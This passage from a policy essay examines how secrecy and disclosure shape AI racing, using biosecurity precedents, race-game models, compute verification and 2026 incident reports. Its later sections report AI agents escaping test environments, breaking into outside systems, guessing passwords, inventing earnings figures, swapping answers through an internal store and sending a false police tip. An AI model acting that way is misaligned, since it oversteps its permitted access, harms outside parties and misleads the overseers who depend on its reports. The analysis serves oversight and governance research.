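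Purely computational research can still receive funding even if it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a country or organisation on a US list of concern. A White House group will monitor AI's use in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the policy does not call for banning AI from hazardous projects.

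The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could prove either too loose or too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology expected the policy's broad categories to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. It also reported that the policy was planned to start in mid-November. An earlier suspension of suspect projects stays in force until federal agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is running. 虎嗅网 put the number of suspended projects at 40, about half of them related to tuberculosis.

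A separate policy of 5 November 2026 covers synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy it from certified suppliers, who must screen orders with government-tested software, verify their customers and report suspicious requests. The rules take full effect in October 2027. They do not apply to privately funded laboratories, although bills before Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

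### How far the comparison with AI goes

The secretive AI developers most likely to build dangerous systems are rich companies and states, which have more in common with the Soviet Union than with al-Qaeda. Like Shevlane and Dafoe, Lewis and colleagues expect sophisticated adversaries to gain less than unsophisticated ones from an easily discovered result. That supports telling defenders about a dangerous capability even if rival developers will hear of it too. It also supports withholding the instructions or weights that would let far less capable people use it.

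Model weights are more hazardous than most biology papers in one respect, because running a model takes suitable hardware but much less skill than acting on a paper's results. A biologist needs materials and practical skills that papers seldom describe, and Lewis and colleagues think this missing know-how may be an important barrier to misuse. AI may also weaken that barrier in biology. In June 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed an open letter, quoted by Nextgov, that warned of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode.

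Biology provides much less evidence about races between competitors. A more transmissible bird flu offered no large profits, so Fouchier's announcement did not start a commercial race, and the leading influenza researchers could agree to pause for a year. An AI company, by contrast, can turn a rival's published method into a product. The biological cases therefore probably understate how much a disclosure can speed up competitors. The Soviet programme is the closest parallel, but the pressure there came from military rivalry rather than customers.

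Government control is also weaker in AI. The United States can influence most academic biology through its grants, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research. Even in biology, the grant rules do not apply to private laboratories that take no federal money.

No known attack has used the mousepox, influenza or horsepox papers, which is mildly reassuring. But few groups have had both the wish and the ability to use them, and a secret state programme would not reveal what it had learned. The record also covers only deliberate misuse, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a disclosure makes a competitor hurry and have an accident.

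The lesson from biology that AI developers can most easily apply is to decide who may see results before announcing them. Fouchier announced his result before anyone had decided who should see the details, but the DNA-screening team agreed on patches and access rules before it published. Before running a dangerous-capability test, a developer can choose who will receive the results. If it waits until a striking score has leaked or appeared in a product launch, it can still protect the details, but its rivals will already know what the model can do.

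## Whether developers who can see each other can slow down together

The influenza researchers who paused their H5N1 experiments in 2012 worked in a small field where news spread quickly. AI developers would give up far more by pausing, and would find it harder to tell whether anyone else had paused. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

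Developers may be willing to slow down if their rivals do, but each needs to know whether the others have. The race models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and their colleagues can't show how this works, because each team chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. In 2026, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in which firms watch each other and react.

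### A race with a finishing point

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm continues, a disaster could permanently wipe out both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, that risk disappears and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

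A firm whose rival has already stopped only has to compare two rates: how fast its profits would grow if it went on, and how likely it would be to lose everything. Suppose going on raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, while the risk of disaster starts at a rate of 10% a year and itself grows at 40%. The firm should stop when the two rates are equal:

0.1 × e^(0.4*t*) = 0.5, so *t* = ln(5) / 0.4 ≈ 4 years

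If the firms can see each other's decisions immediately, the race never goes past four years. Either firm can stop then, confident that the other will see it, have nothing to gain by going on alone, and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this holds in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of plans that neither firm would want to change on its own.

In the example, there is still a 63% chance that the disaster happens before the firms stop. They care only about profits, and a monopolist with the same figures would have gone just as far. Visibility lets rivals avoid taking more risk than either wants, but they may still want to take a lot of risk.

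Now suppose there is a delay, the detection lag, before a firm learns that its rival has stopped. A firm that stops first falls behind until the other notices, and it is still exposed to any disaster the other causes. If the lag is long enough, stopping first does a firm more harm than good. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, but there are still others in which both stop.

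When all the rates are constant, the longest average lag that rules out endless racing is

(*h* − *a* + *b*) / (*r* × *a*)

Here *h* is the risk of disaster, *a* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *b* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *r* is the rate at which it discounts future profits. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the annual rates are *h* = 100%, *a* = 50%, *b* = 25% and *r* = 10%, which gives 15 years. If *r* were 30%, it would be five years. Impatient firms need faster detection because the reward for stopping comes later, when the rival stops too.

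With fast enough detection, both firms always stop eventually. Each still prefers the other to stop first, so they may overshoot the ideal stopping point, but not by much if the detection lag is short.

### When faster detection breaks an agreement

In the model so far, each firm knows that its rival would rather stop than race forever. Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival will never stop, whatever it sees. They call such a rival a "crazy" type, but a developer that sincerely thinks the danger is hype would behave the same way.

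The table applies their formulas to the same example, for a firm that sees only an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. The values are multiples of the firm's current annual profit.

| Average detection lag | Stop on an agreed date | Ignore the date and wait until the rival has visibly stopped | Stop first and hope the rival follows | Never stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.51 | 1.46 | 0.89 | 1.18 |
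| 1 year | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 6 months | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a three-year lag, the firms can keep an agreement to stop on a set date. A firm that waited for proof would keep racing for years after its rival had stopped, risking disaster the whole time, so each firm does better to trust the other and stop.

With a one-year lag, proof arrives sooner, so each developer does better to wait for it than to stop on the agreed date. Neither will go first, because that is still worth less than racing forever. Faster detection has therefore undone the agreement, and both developers keep racing. Going first becomes worthwhile only when the lag falls below about seven months.

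Even then, the firms might not stop. If detection takes six months, Fudenberg and Koh's result guarantees only that the chance of two willing firms racing forever is at most 90%. With instant detection, the limit is about 30%. More trust would lower both limits. Trust of 8% can support an agreement in this example only because disaster is so likely, so the figure is a poor guide to how much trust real companies need.

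Two developers might avoid the trap by slowing down in small steps, so that neither risks much before seeing what the other does. *Racing to Ruin* can't test this, because its firms either race or stop for good.

### Pacing and the longest tolerable lag

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can move at any speed from a complete pause to their top speed, and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction of that top speed. Disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, so a pause doesn't remove the danger until safety research has caught up.

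In this model, "racing" means always going at top speed. "Pacing" means that when firms are level with each other and with safety, they advance only as fast as safety does. A firm that is ahead may keep racing for a while, but if it chooses to pace, it waits for the other to catch up.

Suppose that a year at top speed raises a firm's own profits by 20% (*α*) and lowers its rival's by 10% (*β*), that safety advances at half of top speed (*g*), and that firms discount future profits at 30% a year (*r*). These are the rates from one of the paper's examples divided by ten, so that they look like annual figures. Suppose also that the risk of disaster (*h*) is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Two thresholds then decide what can happen:

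- (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 5% a year. Below this, the firms won't pace, because faster growth is worth the risk even if the rival keeps up.
- (1 − *g*)*α* = 10% a year. Above this, a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so a permanent race is unstable.

Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would rather pace together, but a firm that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

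Detection matters most in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a fixed time *L*, until it deploys the new model. A firm can then race in secret for that long before its rival notices and starts racing as well. To find out whether this pays:

1. Work out the value of pacing, which is 1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1 / 0.25, or 4 times current annual profit.
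2. Work out the value of cheating. With a constant risk, their formula simplifies to 1/*p* − (1/*p* − 1/*q*) × e^(−*pL*), where *p* = *r* − *α* + *βg* + *h* and *q* = *r* − *α* + *β* + *h*.
3. Find the lag at which the two are equal. At a risk of 6%, *p* is 0.21 and *q* is 0.26. Cheating is worth 3.85 if the rival notices immediately and 4.76 if it never does. It is worth exactly 4 at a lag of 0.88 years, or ten and a half months.

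| Risk of disaster per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 4% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% | 10.5 months |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 11% | Pacing can survive any lag |

The greater the danger, the longer the firms can tolerate not seeing each other. That time is shorter in a faster-moving industry. If every rate in the example were ten times higher, including the risk, the 10.5 months would shrink to about one month. A yearly inspection might be enough to sustain an agreement in a slow industry but would be too infrequent in a fast one.

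Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. If safety advanced at three-quarters of top speed, the upper threshold would fall from 10% to 5%, so at a 6% risk, pacing could continue however long the lag. This gives open developers another reason to publish safety methods, since a secretive rival would have less to gain by racing.

Even where these results show that two firms could slow down together, the firms may still race, because racing remains an equilibrium at every level of risk when development is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model is harmless until its developer deploys it. In summer 2026, however, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If unreleased models are dangerous too, rivals may discover a breach only after it has caused harm.

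### When only one side is visible

Both papers give the two firms the same detection lag. Any conclusion about one open developer and one secretive one is an inference from the papers' formulas, not a published result.

In the pacing example with a 6% risk, if the open developer shows its progress immediately and the secretive one can hide its own for two years, only the secretive one gains by cheating. Cheating would be worth 3.85 to the open developer, compared with 4 for pacing. The secretive developer can get about 4.16 by racing in secret, so it cheats. The open developer can't change that by publishing more about itself, because the 4.16 depends on how long its rival can hide. An open developer that understands this will race too.

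The open developer's transparency removes one reason a joint slowdown could fail. A secretive rival no longer has to fear that the open developer is cheating, as Soviet officials feared the United States was doing with biological weapons. That could be enough if fear was the rival's only reason to race.

An open developer can also justify stopping first with less confidence that its rival will follow than a secretive one would need. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, when the rival takes a year to see the stop, stopping first is worthwhile for a firm only if it sees at least an 11% chance that the rival will follow. If the rival would see the stop immediately, a 5% chance is enough. But the open developer may have to wait a long time to learn whether the rival has followed, and if the rival was never going to stop, the open developer has given up its position for nothing.

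### Checking a developer that publishes nothing

Mutual restraint works only if others can find out sooner what a secretive developer is doing, which is hard from outside. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Most proposals for monitoring developers therefore start with the chips they use.

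The simplest method is to have developers declare how much computing power they own and use. The European Union's AI Act already makes developers notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These declarations go to a regulator rather than to competitors, and they are reliable only if the developer is honest. They also become less informative as methods like DeepSeek's let developers train better models with the same computing power.

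Intelligence agencies can check some declarations without anyone's permission. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips busy for 100 days, at 40% of their theoretical speed, and would draw roughly 40 megawatts. A building that uses that much power is hard to hide. Epoch AI already estimates the size of large data centres from satellite images and building permits. A good precedent is the radar that American satellites spotted near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, which broke a treaty on missile defence, as the Soviet government admitted six years later.

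But satellite images can't show whether the chips inside a building are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An agency needs intercepted messages, a spy or a defector to find that out, which can take a long time. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the treaty that banned biological weapons. Intelligence is the most mature of these methods and the only one that needs no cooperation, but nobody can promise how quickly it will work, and private companies mostly have to do without it.

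Inspectors can see more if the developer lets them in, but they need a way to check compliance without learning anything they could take to a competitor. Arms control negotiators solved a simpler version of this problem in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors permanently monitored a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk from outside, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They checked what left each plant and did not need to study the production line.

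An AI developer can make progress without sending anything through a gate, so inspectors would have to examine its computers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this:

1. During training, the chips occasionally save a copy of the model's weights, and the developer records a cryptographic hash of each copy to guard against later changes.
2. The developer also keeps a record of the data and code it used between one copy and the next.
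3. An inspector picks some of these stretches at random, runs them again and checks that the results match.
4. Authorities track the sale of advanced chips, so that the developer can't do its real work on machines nobody knows about.

Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the training. If a developer had falsified 5% of the stretches of training, an inspector who checked 45 stretches at random would have a 90% chance of catching at least one falsified stretch (1 − 0.95⁴⁵). But inspectors would need the data and the weights to repeat the work, so they would have to do it somewhere that both sides trusted.

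Zero-knowledge proofs might remove that need, because they let a developer prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. In 2024 researchers reported that their system, zkLLM, could produce such a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The larger version of DeepSeek's V4 has over 100 times as many parameters, and training a model takes vastly more computation than running it once. On those figures, proving a whole frontier training run was far from practical.

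Even a perfect proof covers only the work a developer has disclosed, so it can't rule out a second data centre. Inspectors can rule one out only if they know where nearly all the advanced chips are, and smuggled or unrecorded chips weaken every other check.

Some of these tools would take years to build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) described six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. It found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. In August 2026 IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its talks with China to start preparing verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

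A government might not have time to wait for better verification tools. The post *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts a crisis in which the president has to decide quickly with whatever tools exist, rather than a multi-year process in which officials learn about compute verification. If so, the first agreement would rest mainly on declarations, intelligence and human inspectors.

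### The calls to pace the frontier

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper that predates these models, proposed that developers stop certain work together whenever one of their AI systems failed a test for dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought a laboratory should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Under this proposal, a public warning that a system had failed would commit rivals to slow down, whereas in Ding's model it may lead them to speed up.

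By summer 2026 many people inside the companies wanted something similar. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", and the number of signatories later reached 1,386. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, which they said the world still lacked. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

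Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a shared view that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. That matches the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm would rather pace itself but races if it expects the other to race.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for a slowdown in the near future. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that a more capable group of agents could soon do catastrophic damage. He thought an extra year or two for work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, each with its own condition:

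- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators such as METR get continuing access to a company, much as an employee would, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others did, and asked governments to make other frontier companies match it.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
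- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei calls the first step the key to verifying any promise to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh agree that an embedded evaluator would shorten the detection lag, because rivals could learn about a company's progress before it released a model. But if only Anthropic has embedded evaluators, the transparency is one-sided and the lag stays the same for every other developer. It is therefore essential to the plan that governments be asked to make other developers match Anthropic.

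Altman and Elon Musk both backed Amodei's call (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps Anthropic had taken towards them (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty creating a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. They make verification central because the two countries don't trust each other.

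The Trump administration has been sceptical. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the terms of *Racing to Ruin*, he thinks China is the type that never stops. If enough people in each country believe this about the other, neither country will stop, even if both would have preferred to. Rendall and colleagues doubt Bessent's premise, because China does not yet seem to them bent on racing to superintelligence. Better verification could help to settle that disagreement.

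Other critics suspect the companies' motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits, which are close to what Amodei now wants.

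These criticisms identify a weakness in the bargain, though they don't show that pacing is a bad idea. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that paces lets its rival catch up, which gives the rival a good reason to cooperate. Amodei instead says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. A secretive company or country that is behind would then be agreeing to stay behind. It would have more to gain by racing in secret, and inspectors would have to work faster to catch it.

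## Whether disclosure by some brings disclosure from the rest

Inspectors would have less to uncover if secretive developers had their own reasons to publish. One possible reason comes from economic theory. If customers, investors or officials assume the worst about a silent company, a company with good news gains by publishing it, and those that remain silent then look even worse.

### How silence comes to look like bad news

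The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, and the process is now called unraveling. Suppose five firms sell products of quality 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. Each firm can prove its quality or keep quiet, but it can't lie. Buyers know the five figures but not which firm has which, so they value every silent firm at the average quality of all the silent firms.

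1. If nobody discloses, buyers value every firm at 30. The firms at 40 and 50 gain by disclosing.
2. The three silent firms now average 20, so the firm at 30 discloses.
3. The last two average 15, so the firm at 20 discloses.
4. Only the firm at 10 is left. Buyers value it at 10 whether it discloses or not.

In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), Robert Verrecchia showed that the process stops early if disclosure is costly. A firm may have to pay for tests and lawyers, or reveal something useful to competitors. Suppose disclosure costs each of the five firms 12. The firm at 50 discloses because it keeps 38, more than the average of 30 it would get by staying silent. The other four average 25, and the firm at 40 discloses because it keeps 28. The remaining three average 20. The firm at 30 would keep only 18 by disclosing, so it stays silent, and buyers value all three at 20, twice the worst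 firm's true quality.

The same steps give these results for other costs:

| Cost of disclosure | Firms that disclose | Value of each silent firm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20, 30, 40 and 50 | 10 |
| 7 | 30, 40 and 50 | 15 |
| 12 | 40 and 50 | 20 |
| 16 | 50 | 25 |
| 21 | None | 30 |

Buyers' expectations also affect which firms disclose. If buyers expected every firm of quality 30 or more to disclose, they would value a silent firm at 15. The firm at 30 would then disclose even at a cost of 12, because it would be left with 18 rather than the 15 it would get by staying silent. A norm of openness can therefore lead a company to disclose without making disclosure any cheaper. But in this example it changes the behavior of only the firm that was almost willing to disclose anyway, and the two worst firms still stay silent.

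Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a silent firm may have nothing to report. Buyers who can't tell whether a firm is ignorant or secretive will judge it less harshly than one they know is hiding something. An AI developer that never tests for a danger has no results to publish, so disclosure by others puts the least pressure on some of the least careful companies.

For disclosure to spread, buyers also have to notice when a developer hasn't disclosed. Before the United States made nutrition labels mandatory in the 1990s, nearly all low-fat salad dressings had them and most high-fat ones did not. Alan Mathios found in a 2000 study that the fattiest dressings lost sales once the law required labels, so some shoppers had not treated a missing label as a warning. Customers who choose an AI model for its price and performance may be even less likely to notice a missing safety report.

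### The physicists who stopped publishing

Rivals can also learn from silence. In February 1939, weeks after German chemists published the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris. Szilard feared a German bomb and suggested that physicists might withhold findings on whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, which could split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. He persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi to delay publication, but Joliot-Curie's team published its evidence of these neutrons in *Nature* in March.

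Szilard's colleagues cabled Paris around the start of April to propose a joint delay in publication, and Joliot-Curie refused. He doubted that every laboratory would comply, and the American press had already reported similar work. The Americans then published as well. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French team's estimate that each fission releases about 3.5 neutrons. Two days later the chemist Paul Harteck and his assistant Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

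The physicists had more success in 1940, after the war had begun. In June the *Physical Review* published the discovery of element 93, and British scientists protested. The American physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee to review papers on fission before journals printed them, and scientists agreed to hold back the sensitive ones. Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues submitted a report on plutonium in January 1941, but the *Physical Review* did not print it until 1946. Germany had occupied Paris in June 1940, so Joliot-Curie could no longer undo an agreement among the Americans.

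In 1940 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, and a colleague announced that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flerov, then serving in the air force, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded. He found no response and almost nothing on fission, and the leading American nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing. Flerov concluded that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to say so.

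Soviet spies had already reported British plans for a bomb, so Flerov's letter was only one of several reasons the Soviet government decided that September to restart uranium research. Secrecy still protected the details. At Szilard's insistence, Fermi had not published measurements showing that pure graphite would work in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe got a discouraging result for graphite, probably because of impurities, and the German project relied on scarce heavy water instead. Historians disagree about how much withholding Fermi's measurements mattered, since the German army may have rejected purer graphite because of its cost.

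Flerov could draw his conclusion only because physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939. An AI developer that usually publishes its work but suddenly stops reporting results in one area may alert its rivals in the same way. A developer that has never published much gives no such clue, so it can hide a single discovery more easily.

### How one incident report led to others

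The best evidence that disclosure by one AI developer can prompt disclosure by others comes from the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Nine days later, it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and it urged other developers to do similar reviews.

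That search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also turned out to involve internet access. Anthropic found the set in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

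Unraveling doesn't explain Anthropic's disclosure very well, because Anthropic seems not to have known about the incidents until it searched, and so had nothing to hide. It mainly learned from OpenAI's report what to look for. Finding the incidents had a direct safety benefit, since all four came from tests built by one outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies' systems in May while looking for a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two. Irregular, a third-party evaluator, had run tests that led to similar breaches by models from several companies. It says it told all the relevant laboratories in late July and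 has since fixed the problems. But Google said nothing in public until 18 September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had found out.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), Google explained its silence by saying the incident was not an example of "misalignment". The model had mistaken real companies for part of the test and stopped when it realised. That may be a fair description of the model's behaviour, but outsiders could not judge it until they knew about the incident. They also had no reason to think badly of Google for its silence, because they didn't know the company had anything to report.

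OpenAI had not volunteered everything either. In early September, outside researchers revealed that its agents had misbehaved on a German wiki. OpenAI then said it was "past time for us to define standards" for reporting such incidents, Gizmodo reported. On 16 September it published its procedure, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six more reports. In one case, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, then invented earnings figures when it could not retrieve the real ones. In another, models used an internal software store as a message board to swap answers.

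Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe how the procedure works:

1. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it.
2. If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI will publish a report within six business days. If it needs a minor investigation, the limit is 12.
3. Complex cases, generally those that involve other organisations, go on a slower track. OpenAI may issue an early notice but can delay the details for legal or security reasons.
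4. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to disclose can take it to senior leaders.

OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. But the company still decides what counts as misalignment and how complex a case is. Incidents that affect outsiders, who most need to know quickly, are also the most likely to go on the slower disclosure track.

### What the reports cost

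Disclosure brought OpenAI and Anthropic a lot of official attention. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI in September, after the Hugging Face breach, and later subpoenaed it for more information about its security. The subpoena came a day after reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, would probably step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

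OpenAI had also reported the breach to the European Union's AI Office. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says the office considered the report insufficient and opened an investigation. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came out on 9 October. In it, Anthropic described less serious cases, some of them on US government websites, and said they had minimal effect. It had briefed the White House and notified each agency. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, gives some details. In one case, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website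 and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. In another, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The police criticised Anthropic for taking about two months to detect and report the tip. The White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. The model sent the tip in July, and Anthropic noticed it in late September and told the police in early October. A strict reporting deadline would have saved only days, while better monitoring could have saved most of the two months.

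OpenAI's worst delay came after it discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It took a month to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

Criticism of late reports should make companies that intend to disclose do it faster, but it could discourage disclosure by a company that has already waited a month and can still say nothing. Another deterrent, Hoefer notes, is that a candid report shows plaintiffs and prosecutors what a company knew and when. A report can also reveal capabilities to competitors. For example, OpenAI's July announcement showed that its models could exploit a previously unknown software flaw.

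### Whether silence was cheaper

Google is the closest available comparison. It stayed silent for about seven weeks after Irregular's warning. The reported European plan names OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, and California's subpoena went to OpenAI. On that evidence, Google faced less scrutiny than the two companies that came forward.

But silence may not be the reason. OpenAI's models broke out through an unknown flaw, attacked a major technology company's working systems and reached some private data, while Gemini used simple methods on systems it mistook for a test. Regulators would probably have paid more attention to OpenAI even if all three companies had reported at once. OpenAI also couldn't count on keeping its incident quiet, because Hugging Face could have reported it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that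 the public learned of recent incidents from hacked companies, independent researchers and government evaluators as well as from developers.

The chance of exposure matters a great deal to a company that is deciding whether to report. If *D* is the cost of coming forward, *E* the cost when somebody else reveals the incident, and *p* the chance that somebody does, silence is cheaper when

*p* × *E* < *D*

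If being exposed by others harms a developer twice as much as coming forward, the developer does better by staying silent when the chance of exposure is below 50%. Google's chance of exposure was high, because an outside evaluator knew what had happened, three companies had been hacked, and rivals were disclosing breaches in similar tests. The chance is much lower for a developer that runs all its tests in-house and whose models have not yet harmed anyone outside the company. Such a developer can keep quiet even if it expects exposure to be very damaging.

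More disclosure by open companies can raise *p* for the others, since it gives journalists and researchers something to look for. It can also change *D* in either direction. After several companies have admitted to similar incidents, another admission may attract less attention. But if officials open a new investigation after each report, the next company will expect disclosure to do it more harm. Nobody can yet say which effect was stronger in 2026, because incidents that companies successfully conceal leave no public record.

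### Which kinds of disclosure have spread

Asking developers for information and publishing their scores seemed, for a time, to lead some of them to disclose more. In the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford published in October 2023, ten developers averaged 37 out of 100. Seven months later the average was 58. Much of the improvement came from companies that answered the researchers' questions, and developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items.

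The effect did not last, as most of the companies declined to submit a report for the 2025 edition. Companies that kept quiet usually scored badly. That penalty should set off unraveling, but most companies accepted it. The items with the lowest scores, such as training data and computing power, are among those most useful to competitors, so Verrecchia's explanation fits fairly well.

Published safety frameworks became more common over the same years. Developers give up relatively little by disclosing a framework because it reveals little about how to build a model. Governments had also obtained promises at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, and California was about to require them, so the early publishers' example can explain only part of the increase.

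Companies have also delayed or skipped disclosures when releasing new models. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, as Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts. Both companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google's promise didn't clearly set a deadline, so the delay may not have technically broken it, but for weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

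Companies' reports to investors show a similar gap between general statements and specific events. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) examined more than 30,000 annual filings by over 7,000 U.S. companies. The share that mentioned a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024, but many statements were generic or gave few details about what the company was doing to reduce the risk.

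Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 AI incidents, taken from a public database that relies on news reports, to 21 US-listed companies. They then searched each company's main filings from the 12 months after each incident for any mention of it.

| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
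| Only general language about that type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Even the general language covered both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. The few incidents that companies reported mostly had large financial effects or legal consequences. Zillow, a property company, reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported $478 million for its self-driving business, Cruise. Companies reported severe incidents slightly more often than limited ones, but with only seven reported cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

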